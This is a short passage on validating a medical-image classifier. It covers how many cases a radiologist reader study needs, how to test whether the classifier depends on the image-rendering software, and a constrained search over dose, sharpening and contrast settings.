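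The reader study needs to be fairly large. If no reading changes in *n* independent cases, the true rate of change could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Showing that an edit alters fewer than 1% of readings would take about 300 cases with no changes, and more if readers are inconsistent.

If the classifier's scores changed on both the generated and the reprocessed images but the radiologists' grades did not, the classifier would depend on how the software renders the image. Testing whether it had learned a shortcut would still require a training experiment like those described earlier, with the software version as the planted cue.

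A search for worst cases would still be useful in such a study if it varied only the named settings. It could look for the combination of dose, sharpening and contrast that changes the most predictions. The hospital could then set a machine to those values and image a test object to find out whether the combination is possible.
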